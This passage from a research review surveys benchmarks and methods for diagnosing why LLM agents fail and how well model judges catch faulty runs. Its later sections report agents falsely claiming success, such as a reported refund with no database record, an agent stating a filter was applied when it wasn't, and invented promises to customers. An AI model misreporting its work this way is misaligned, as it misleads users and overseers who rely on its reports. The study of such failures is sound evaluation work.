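To test AgentScope, the researchers built AgentErrata, a set of 303 failed traces with known causes. They started with successful runs by three agent systems on web browsing and programming tasks. They inserted a fault into each run, such as a repeated loop or an ignored instruction, and checked by hand that the resulting trace made sense. The set contains ten types of failure in roughly equal numbers.

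| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language-model judge | 19–21% | 18–19% |
| AgentScope | 42–44% | 45–46% |

The table shows how often each method named the right type of failure. The plain judge read the whole trace at once, with a description of the failure types in its prompt. The ranges cover runs with and without the correct solution to the agent's task. Including the solution made almost no difference, so knowing the right answer evidently doesn't help much in working out why an agent failed.

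The scoring rule is generous because a method that names several types gets credit if any of them is right. With ten equally common types, one random guess would score 10% and four different guesses would score 40%. AgentScope's final stage selects a single failure, so it may have gained little from the rule, but the researchers don't report how many types each method named.

The paper also doesn't report accuracy for each failure type. Its appendices show how the 303 traces divide among the ten types, but not how often AgentScope recognised insufficient context or confused it with a context miss. Each type has only about 30 traces, so those figures would be rough anyway. The overall score of 42–46% can't show whether AgentScope makes this distinction well, though it matters most for choosing between a new plan and a new search.

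The inserted faults may also differ from natural ones. Every run originally succeeded, so the agent must have had the information it needed before the researchers changed the trace. A gap made by editing a finished run might be more or less obvious than one left by a poor search.

### Knowing what to ask

An agent that notices missing information must also work out what to ask for. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models logic, maths and planning problems that each lacked exactly one fact. The planning problems were written in PDDL, with part of the starting situation left out. Models had difficulty choosing the right question even when they could solve the complete problem. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) extends the test to several missing facts, so a model must also decide when it knows enough to stop asking.

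In those tests, an answer is impossible without the missing fact. Missing information is harder to notice in real planning, because an agent can usually produce a plan that looks complete but turns out to be unworkable. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 such tasks, including vehicle routing and staff scheduling. The agent receives a request and a set of records, some of them out of date. An operator, either a person or a simulated user, knows the facts that the records lack.

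One task is to plan door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as the time vehicle 1 must be back, but today it must be back by 10:00. The request and the records contain no hint of this change, so the gap is as hard to see as the one in case A.

Some hidden facts don't affect the best plan, and a good agent shouldn't waste questions on them. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate what each fact is worth. They first define the loss of a plan as 1 if it can't be carried out, and otherwise as the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing fact h is then

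regret(h) = min over plans x of max(loss of x without h, loss of x with h)

The agent picks the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and the regret is how bad that outcome is. Suppose the records list hotels at $190, $200 and $250 a night, and the agent doesn't know whether the cheapest is full. The safest choice is the $200 hotel, which makes the trip cost $700. If the $190 hotel had room, the trip could have cost $680, so the regret is 20/680, or about 0.03. Not knowing whether the $250 hotel is full has a regret of zero, because the best plan doesn't use it.

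The benchmark pairs useful facts with similar ones that have zero regret. In the ride task, vehicle 2 must also be back earlier than the records say, but the same plan is best either way. An agent that asks about everything would find both facts, while an agent that thinks about its plan would ask about vehicle 1.

The value of a fact can also change as the agent learns others, so an agent can't simply rank its questions at the start and work down the list. Vehicle 1's earlier return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. The regret for a 25-minute limit on rides rises from zero for the first agent to 0.141 for the second.

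Tang and colleagues told the agents that their first plan would be carried out and that they should ask before planning. Even so, the first plans of four leading models were infeasible on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the researchers supplied all the facts. For the best model, average loss rose from 0.03 with all the facts supplied to 0.60 without them. These models could plan well with complete information, so most of the failures came from not obtaining it.

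The agents also targeted their questions poorly. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that affected the plan and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. On large problems, asking more questions didn't fix the first plan.

The test is harder than many real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing. The researchers included this rule because otherwise a single question could have revealed every hidden fact. A helpful dispatcher might well answer such a broad question, although people also forget things that nobody asks about directly.

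When the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. In a separate comparison on 22 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dealt with either human operators or an ordinary simulated user:

| Operator | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Simulated user | 48.5% | 6.1% |

Rejection helped a great deal in both cases, because the agent could tell from it that its information was wrong or incomplete. But after a wrong plan, the simulated user left out the fact needed to correct it in 7% of replies, while human operators left it out in 43%. Training models to ask for missing information can also depend on unrealistically helpful replies. In *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), models learned to stop and request a missing premise, but the training environment always supplied the correct one. The researchers acknowledge that real users may refuse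 to answer, be unsure or give only part of the information.

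## How accurately can a model name the agent and step that caused a failure?

When several agents share a task, a failed run leaves a trace of what each agent did, often dozens of steps long. To repair the system, a developer has to find where in the trace the run went wrong. Bi and colleagues' AgentScope identifies the type of failure. Other researchers have a language model, which they call a judge, read the trace and identify the agent and step responsible.

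### Which mistake counts?

People can agree on everything that happened in a run and still disagree about who caused the failure. Suppose four agents plan and book the two-night trip, again with a $700 budget and a $300 flight:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search agent | Finds hotels at $190, $250 and $280 a night, but reports only the two dearer ones |
| 2 | Planner | Writes an $800 plan with the $250 hotel, without asking for anything cheaper |
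| 3 | Critic | Approves the plan, although its job is to check the budget |
| 4 | Booking agent | Pays for the trip, with no refund |

The simplest definition of the responsible step is the first mistake, which the search agent made here. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses this definition, but notes that it doesn't suit runs that succeed because a later step makes up for a mistake, or runs that fail without any single decisive mistake.

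In Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, the cause of a failure is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. That mistake is again the search agent's if the planner would have used the $190 hotel once it was reported. If the planner would have overlooked the hotel, as in case B, and the critic would still have approved the plan, a full report from the search agent would not have prevented the failure. Applying this definition therefore requires predicting how the other agents would have behaved.

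Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

```
t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation
     after step t ends in failure
```

Read literally, this picks the booking agent, because any agent could still have noticed the problem before the payment. But Chen and colleagues add that if a later agent has the job of catching an error, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it. In their example, one agent makes up a fact, a verifier lets it through two steps later, and they blame the verifier. By the same rule, the critic is to blame for the failure on the hotel trip.

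| Definition | Agent blamed | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | Search agent | Report every hotel found |
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | Search agent, if the planner would have used the cheaper hotel | Report every hotel found |
| Failure inevitable, read literally | Booking agent | Confirm the total before paying |
| Failure inevitable, allowing for roles | Critic | Add up the prices |

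The planner never received the $190 price, so for the planner this was a case of missing information. A benchmark that labels the critic as the cause records only the false pass. Fixing the critic is worth doing because it would stop the booking, but the planner would still have only the same two hotels to choose from. The user gets a valid plan only if someone also fixes the search agent's report.

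These moments can be several steps apart in real runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The median step was 7 for the decisive mistake, about 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble.

Two people labelled every run and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels they reviewed, which may explain some of the agreement. The researchers also point out that an agent's failure to recover doesn't prove that recovery was impossible.

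*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates the decisive step by rerunning agents from points within a failed run. In the 47 runs where this gave a clear result, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. The chance of success dropped suddenly in 17 of these runs and declined gradually in the other 30, which makes it harder to attribute those failures to one step.

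The agent was usually reading something at the decisive step. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits to the code, but language-model judges put 31% of their labels on edits. The paper attributes this to the judges blaming the step where a wrong idea enters the code, when the agent had formed the idea earlier. If that is right, many of these agents had the information they needed and misread it, which is a planner error. The exact locations of the decisive steps are uncertain, though. When the researchers gave the agents a full budget of steps on ten of the runs, the decisive step stayed within three steps of the original result in only six.

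### The first benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs with labels from human experts. Teams of agents that a program assembled automatically produced 126 of them, averaging about nine steps, and hand-built systems produced the other 58, averaging about 29. The benchmark shows the log to a judge in three ways:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the mistake.
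- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

In the original tests, GPT-4o as the judge named the right agent in 51–54% of cases and the right step in 12.5–13.5%, according to Chen and colleagues. Step accuracy was highest when the judge read each run step by step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) quotes 25.5% for the shorter runs and 8.8% for the longer ones. A rule that always named the last step would have been right on 12% of the longer runs.

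The faulty agent is easier to name than the faulty step, partly because a run usually has fewer agents than steps. A 29-step run may involve only a handful of agents, and a judge can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. Naming the agent can be enough for a developer who only wants to know which agent's prompt to rewrite, but restarting a run from the faulty step requires identifying the step too.

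### What the judge can see

The Who&When logs show what each agent wrote, but not everything it had read. Suppose such a log of the hotel trip included the search agent's raw results, which listed all three hotels. The judge couldn't tell whether the planner had received those results or only the shortened report, so it couldn't distinguish a planner error from missing information. Chen and colleagues examined the benchmark's 184 failures and concluded that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of them from the outputs alone.

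A second benchmark, TraceElephant, also records the agents' inputs. It has 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent and Magentic-One are teams of agents that answer research questions, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software. For every step, the judge can see the prompt, the messages and tool results the agent received, and the agent's output. The judge also gets metadata, such as the list of agents and the system's code.

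The main tests again used GPT-4o, by then an old model. In the best static version, GPT-4o worked as an agent itself and could open individual steps as it needed them:

| What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and a way to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace, without the task's correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
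| Full trace and re-running, without the correct answer | 60.6% | 27.6% |

Seeing the inputs and metadata nearly doubled step accuracy. The inputs mattered more: hiding only them cut accuracy to 19%, compared with 23% when only the metadata was hidden. In the first three rows, the judge also knew the task's correct answer or, for software repairs, the test results. A working agent wouldn't have this information, so the last two rows are more realistic.

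On TraceElephant, reading the whole log at once gave a step accuracy of 28.1%, compared with 16.7% for reading it step by step. Chen and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step prompts grew too long for GPT-4o to handle. Binary search came last at 12.9%. With this method, one wrong choice discards the half of the log that contains the answer. A run of 32 steps takes five choices, so a judge that picked the right half 80% of the time would find the right step in only 0.8⁵ = 33% of cases.

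Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where a central agent directs a fixed team. The judge named the right step for 8% of early failures, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of late ones. A bad division of the task may have no visible effect until several later steps have failed, which gives the judge more steps to choose from. This difficulty matters especially for plans, because planners and the agents directing the team caused 18–29% of the failures, depending on the system.

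### Testing a suspect by replay

A developer can test a diagnosis by correcting the suspected mistake and seeing what happens. Chen and colleagues automated this in three stages. The judge first lists up to three suspected steps and describes what each should have produced. The system then replays the run up to a suspected step and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake. Finally, the judge checks whether the expected behaviour appears or the old problem returns in the next three steps.

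Replay raised step accuracy by three percentage points, or about six more of the 220 cases. The gain may be small because the judge can test only the candidate errors it proposed. The researchers also don't run the corrected version to the end. They explain that many failures came from flaws in a system's design, so one correction often wouldn't have rescued the run, and that random variation makes the effect hard to see over longer stretches.

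Because replay stops after three steps, it tests only whether a correction improves the agent's behaviour in those steps, not whether the correction would have saved the run or whether failure had become inevitable. On the hotel trip, one replay could confirm that the planner picks the $190 hotel once the search agent reports it, and another that the critic rejects the $800 plan when told to add up the prices. Both corrections work, so whether to blame the search agent or the critic still depends on the definition.

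### How far experts agree

Three annotators with experience of building such systems labelled TraceElephant independently, reaching a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. People, too, find it harder to agree on the step than on the agent. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, so these figures aren't percentages and don't set an upper limit for the judge's 30.3%. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, so the final labels don't show how uncertain the first judgments were.

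Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues define the responsible step as the one where failure becomes inevitable, but in describing the labelling they also call it the step where the failure "originates". For the hotel trip, a labeller would choose the critic's step under the first definition and the search agent's under the second.

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that there is often no single correct step to blame for a failure. They asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The experts had different ideas of how the task should have gone. If an agent writes code before searching the web, for example, one expert may see a mistake where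 another sees a reasonable approach.

These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat, because they leave out the steps the experts agreed were fine. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert and a lenient one would mark different steps even if they agreed about the main cause. Still, if the experts all agreed on only a sixth of the marked steps, a benchmark that accepts one answer will sometimes count a judge's sensible diagnosis as wrong.

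In and colleagues run each judge model three times, rank the steps by how often it blames them, and compare this ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random guesses. Combining three different models scored higher than running any one of them three times, reaching up to 0.50 on the long runs.

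The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks understated how well language models attribute failures. This is partly convincing, but a judge can do much better than random guessing and still be unreliable. A ranked list is useful to a developer who can inspect several steps, but a loop choosing between another search and another draft needs the top answer to be right.

People also have trouble telling planner errors from missing information. The annotators in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marked a set of contributing steps in each failed run, and they had to discuss cases in which the blame could fall on either the agent's reasoning or an uninformative tool result. Under one of their rules, trying different keywords counts as reasonable exploration, but every repeat of a failed query counts as the agent's mistake, even if the first empty result was nobody's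 fault.

Judgments are more consistent when the question is broader. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people and models judged whether a failed coding run was the fault of the agent or of a defective task. People agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.929, and the best model judge, GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run code, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's failures, which resembles mistaking case B for case C.

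### How good are current judges?

Newer models do much better on Who&When than GPT-4o did. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five of them with ordinary prompts:

| Judge | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
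| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages imply that the tests used about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long runs is a single case. But the improvement since 2025 is far too large to be noise, and it came from better models without any special method. The best of these judges still names the wrong step in nearly half of the short runs and about three fifths of the long ones.

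Other tests give similar results. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the decisive step 45.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated runs. Specialised methods have reached about the same level. The best one in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) narrows the log to a set of candidate steps before passing it to the judge. It named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%.

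The value of these scores depends on where the labels came from. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers by changing records in a database. They searched 596 failed runs for changes that made the customer's goal unreachable, checking whether the correct actions could still succeed after each change. Only 66 runs, or 11%, contained such a change. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still reachable.

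Some runs have no step at which failure became inevitable, so the researchers label the step where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On three of their test sets, a rule that always named the last step was right 67–96% of the time, and no judge matched it. GPT-4o tended to pick an earlier cause, which might well be more useful to a developer. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral Small, to name the step where the agent gave up, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, so most of its apparent mistakes on that set had come from using a different definition.

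Always naming the last step works badly where agents tend to fail through harmful actions. The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step also varies greatly, and reached 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom support tasks. Naagarajan and Streif suggest reporting a judge's score as its gain over the best rule based only on position. The best published methods on Who&When do much better than such rules, with a step accuracy of 52% on the short runs, compared with 16% for always naming the first step.

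Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue to failure. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. The inserted error is the first mistake, and since the original run succeeded without it, it is also the mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Both definitions therefore lead to the same step here, unlike in some versions of the hotel trip.

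Inserted errors may, however, look different from the text around them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier that saw each step without the rest of the run. On two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, the classifier found the faulty step in 95–100% of runs. GPT-4.1, which could compare steps, found it in 58.8% of runs on one of these systems. The classifier couldn't detect that a step contradicted an earlier one, so it must have relied on something in the wording.

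On a different benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, the same kind of classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors but lost to it on the natural ones. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can diagnose real failures. Missing information would be especially hard for the classifier, because a plan based on two expensive hotels looks normal until you compare it with the search results.

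### Do judges know more than they say?

A judge may name the wrong step because it didn't identify the one that caused the failure, or because it identified that step but gave a different answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for signs of the second possibility in seven small open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model processes a log, it represents each step internally as a list of numbers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score, to score the labelled mistake higher than the other steps. On new runs, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

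The researchers also tried to improve the models' own answers with a method they call grafting. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. The researchers found that some heads tended to focus on the faulty step, while others strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and adds a signal for the winning step to the second.

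| Step accuracy, range over the seven models | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompting methods | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

The probe beat the best prompt for every model. For Qwen 7B, step accuracy on the short runs rose from 14.3% with the best prompt to 47.6% with the probe, nearly as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Grafting also helped every model, though usually less than the probe did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers.

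The probe had an advantage, however, because it was trained on labelled runs and the prompted models weren't. It could have learned what the labelled steps in this benchmark tend to look like, as the single-step classifier did with inserted errors. The comparison would be fairer if the study had included a classifier trained on the same labels using only each step's text or position. Grafting needs no labels for a new run, but the researchers used labels to choose which heads vote.

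In the grafting experiment, intervening on a few heads improved the answers, which is hard to explain unless those heads carried some information about the mistake. It is unclear whether that information identifies the step that caused the failure or only marks a step as unusual. The experiment also doesn't show that leading models have a similar gap between the information they carry and the answers they give. Testing for one requires access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

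### When one error leads to another

Naming one step works poorly for runs with several errors. TRAIL, a benchmark in which people marked every error they found, has an average of four per trace, and 81% of its traces have more than one. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, use the links between errors to help a judge find them. Their method starts with labelled traces and looks for pairs of error types in which A tends to come before B and B is more common when A has occurred:

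```
order(A, B)  = share of traces with both errors in which A came first
lift(A, B)   = P(B given A) − P(B without A)
weight(A, B) = √(order × lift)
```

Suppose a search error comes before a planning error in 80% of the traces that contain both. If planning errors occur in 60% of traces with a search error and 20% of those without, the link from search errors to planning errors has a weight of √(0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2)), or about 0.57. On TRAIL, the researchers kept links with a weight of at least 0.35.

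Error A can be strongly linked to error B without causing it, for example if a confusing task causes both. To check some of the links, the researchers had a language model rewrite the step containing error A and let the agent continue from there. If error B then became less common, they counted the link as causal. For instance, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of the context.

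The judge first lists the errors it sees in a trace. It then receives a list of linked errors, which often follow from the first ones, and checks the trace for them. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score out of 100 for naming the right types of error rose from 33.5 to 42.1 on research questions and from 26.7 to 39.0 on software tasks. This score improved for every model on the software tasks and for seven of eight on the research questions.

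The links came from the same traces the researchers used for testing, which could have inflated these gains. When the researchers repeated the experiment on TRAIL with separate traces for two of the models, the scores still rose, by 8.4 and 2.4 points.

Telling a judge which errors tend to occur together did little to help it locate them. With this information, Gemini 2.5 Pro got both the type and the location right for 15.3% of errors on the research questions, up from 13.7%, and for 2.0% on the software tasks, up from 1.4%. The biggest gains in detecting errors were in planning and coordination, where the share the model detected rose from 26.5% to 50.8% on the research questions. Planning errors often followed from earlier ones, so detecting the earlier error helped a judge detect the later one.

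The causal test may not detect the effects of missing information. When the agent continued from a corrected step, the researchers kept all the tool results from the original run. This isolates the correction's effect on the agent's reasoning, but it prevents a better search from returning anything new. If an agent had searched for hotels on the wrong dates, the corrected search would still return the old hotels and the planner would still go over budget. The test could then show no link between the bad search and the bad plan, even though the search caused the bad plan.

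## When is the critic the one that is wrong?

Before a critic can explain why a plan failed, it has to decide whether the plan failed. In case D of the hotel example, the critic rejected a valid $680 plan, so any diagnosis would have been of a failure that never happened. A false pass leaves a real failure undiagnosed. Most research on these mistakes concerns judges that read finished runs, but a critic reviewing a plan must likewise tell good work from bad using the information available to it.

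### Flagging a fault without detecting it

A common way to test a judge is to give it faulty runs and measure its recall, the share it flags. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed that a judge can have high recall without detecting anything.

The test uses a simulated refund desk. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility before it refunds the exact amount or escalates the case. A script that follows this procedure produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the result.

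Two judges, both using the open-weight model Qwen2.5 14B, reviewed the runs. One saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
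| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Skips the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | +66 | 96% | +96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +16 | 18% | +18 |

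For the first four faults, the reply-only judge received identical text for the faulty and correct runs, so it could not tell them apart. It still flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, because it tended to flag certain replies whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated because the purchase was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Recall was highest for the two faults that can occur only when a refund is due.

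Paired discrimination removes this effect by comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

```
paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged
                        − share of their correct originals flagged
```

The reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 runs with invented promises (50%) and 17 of the 50 originals (34%), a difference of 16 percentage points. It also flagged 17 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the wrong thing. Compared with the same 17 flagged originals, that is a difference of zero.

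Comparing recall with the overall false-alarm rate can overstate how well a judge detects faults. Across the four faults that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 109 of 200 faulty runs (54.5%). It also flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs (33%). The 21.5-point difference comes entirely from the faults being concentrated in the refund cases, so it doesn't show that the judge detected them.

A judge can also reach high recall by flagging nearly every run. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, for a recall of 99% and a paired discrimination of about zero. Recall can also change while the judge's input stays the same. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the first four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%.

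### What the judge sees and what it is told to do

The step-checking judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. That sample is small enough that the judge's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of runs were faulty, about 40% of the runs it flagged would be correct.

This judge had both more information and different instructions. In a further experiment, Mohammadi varied the two separately:

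| What the judge saw | What it was told | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −1 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | +69 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | +100 | 0% |

Telling a judge to check steps it couldn't see had no effect, much as hiding the agents' inputs limited failure attribution. When the judge could see the steps, the instruction helped it catch many more of the subtler faults. A judge that could see the steps but was asked only about the reply still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or had skipped the eligibility check, but it caught 32 of the 50 invented products and only 6 of the 50 repeated look-ups. Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld critic also approved many more bad plans when it had no instructions on how to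 check them.

The judge could check every step and still miss a false claim in the agent's reply. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appeared in the trace. The judge found all six steps correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 92%. The test used four invented promises. The judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined, even though its prompt included the rule that a reply may assert only what the agent has observed. A separate check of the reply against the trace might help, but the study doesn't test one.

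A majority vote over three reviews tripled the cost without a measurable improvement. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, none of the three reviews contained an objection. Voting helped Bohnet and colleagues' critic, but it can only correct mistakes that vary from one review to the next.

The perfect scores on inserted faults also didn't carry over to an agent's own mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 refund cases itself, 13 runs failed the automatic checks, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, though it had flagged 44 of the 50 inserted early stops in the same round of tests. The inserted early stops ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the case. In the 7 runs the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that sounded like a resolution. The reply-only judge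 flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks.

### Too lenient or too strict

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on agents' own successes and failures. Experts judged whether agents had succeeded in 1,302 runs that involved using websites to shop, post on forums or manage office tasks. In a sample that two experts reviewed, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

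The main measure was precision, the share of the judge's approved runs that had succeeded. None of the 12 model judges reached 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each one approved were failures. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge approved, so a judge with low recall wrongly rejects many successful runs.

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had the opposite weakness. They were right about 83.8% of the runs they approved, but they approved only 55.9% of the successful ones. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the check rejected the answer because it accepted only the name. Such checks are consistent, but their rules can be narrower than what the user wanted.

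These errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%. Under the rules, the rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, and with a GPT-4o judge they were 50.0% and 52.6%. The rules underestimated both agents and the judge overestimated them, but both methods ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

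Some of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's account. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, and the agent put the right cereal in the cart but never bought it. The judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that the filter was in place. The judge repeated the claim and approved the run.

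Newer judges approve far fewer failed runs. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested four judges on 292 of the same benchmark's runs, of which 32% were successful:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Rule-based checks (2025) | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% |
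| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 54.3% |

The first two rows come from a larger set of runs, and the prompts differed, so the comparison across years is rough. Still, the typical mistake seems to have changed from false passes to false alarms. The percentages imply that Opus 5.5 approved 56 runs, only 6 of which had failed, but rejected 42 of the 92 successful runs.

A judge's precision and recall depend partly on its confidence threshold for approving a run. Subramanian therefore also reports AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus 5.5 scored 0.933 and Haiku 5.5 scored 0.874, so even Haiku could usually tell good runs from bad. A developer could lower Haiku's threshold so that it approves more of the good runs, but it would also approve more of the bad ones.

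### Agents that claim success after failing

False passes are especially likely when a failed agent reports that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures how often it happens. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of either.

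On τ²-bench, the customer-service test, agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 36% of the failures the agent claimed success, in 44% it reported the failure or handed the customer to someone else, and the rest were ambiguous. False claims of success ranged from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

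False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated user can also check the state of the system. This may be because agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check them. But telecom was the only domain where the user could do this, and it may differ in other ways.

The rate was higher on AppWorld, a test in which coding agents use apps for email, payments and shopping, then record their own success or failure in a database. Agents recorded a success in 75.8% of the failed runs that Advani analysed. Those runs came from older models such as GPT-4o, and the analysis excluded agents that never report failure and runs with no recorded status.

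Newer agents also claim to have finished tasks they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of interfaces through which agents control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. An agent can fail a task even when every action succeeds, and telling the agent when an individual action had failed reduced false claims of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failed episodes.

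Model judges did poorly at spotting false successes on τ²-bench. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to distinguish them from real successes, using five different prompts. The best AUROC was 0.64, from Claude when it didn't see the agent's closing message. Giving it the full specification of the task didn't help. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, they rated those with confident wording as much more successful than those in which the agent admitted failure.

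A simple text classifier scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It counts words and pairs of words in the agent's closing message and learns which ones tend to accompany false success. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a model judge.

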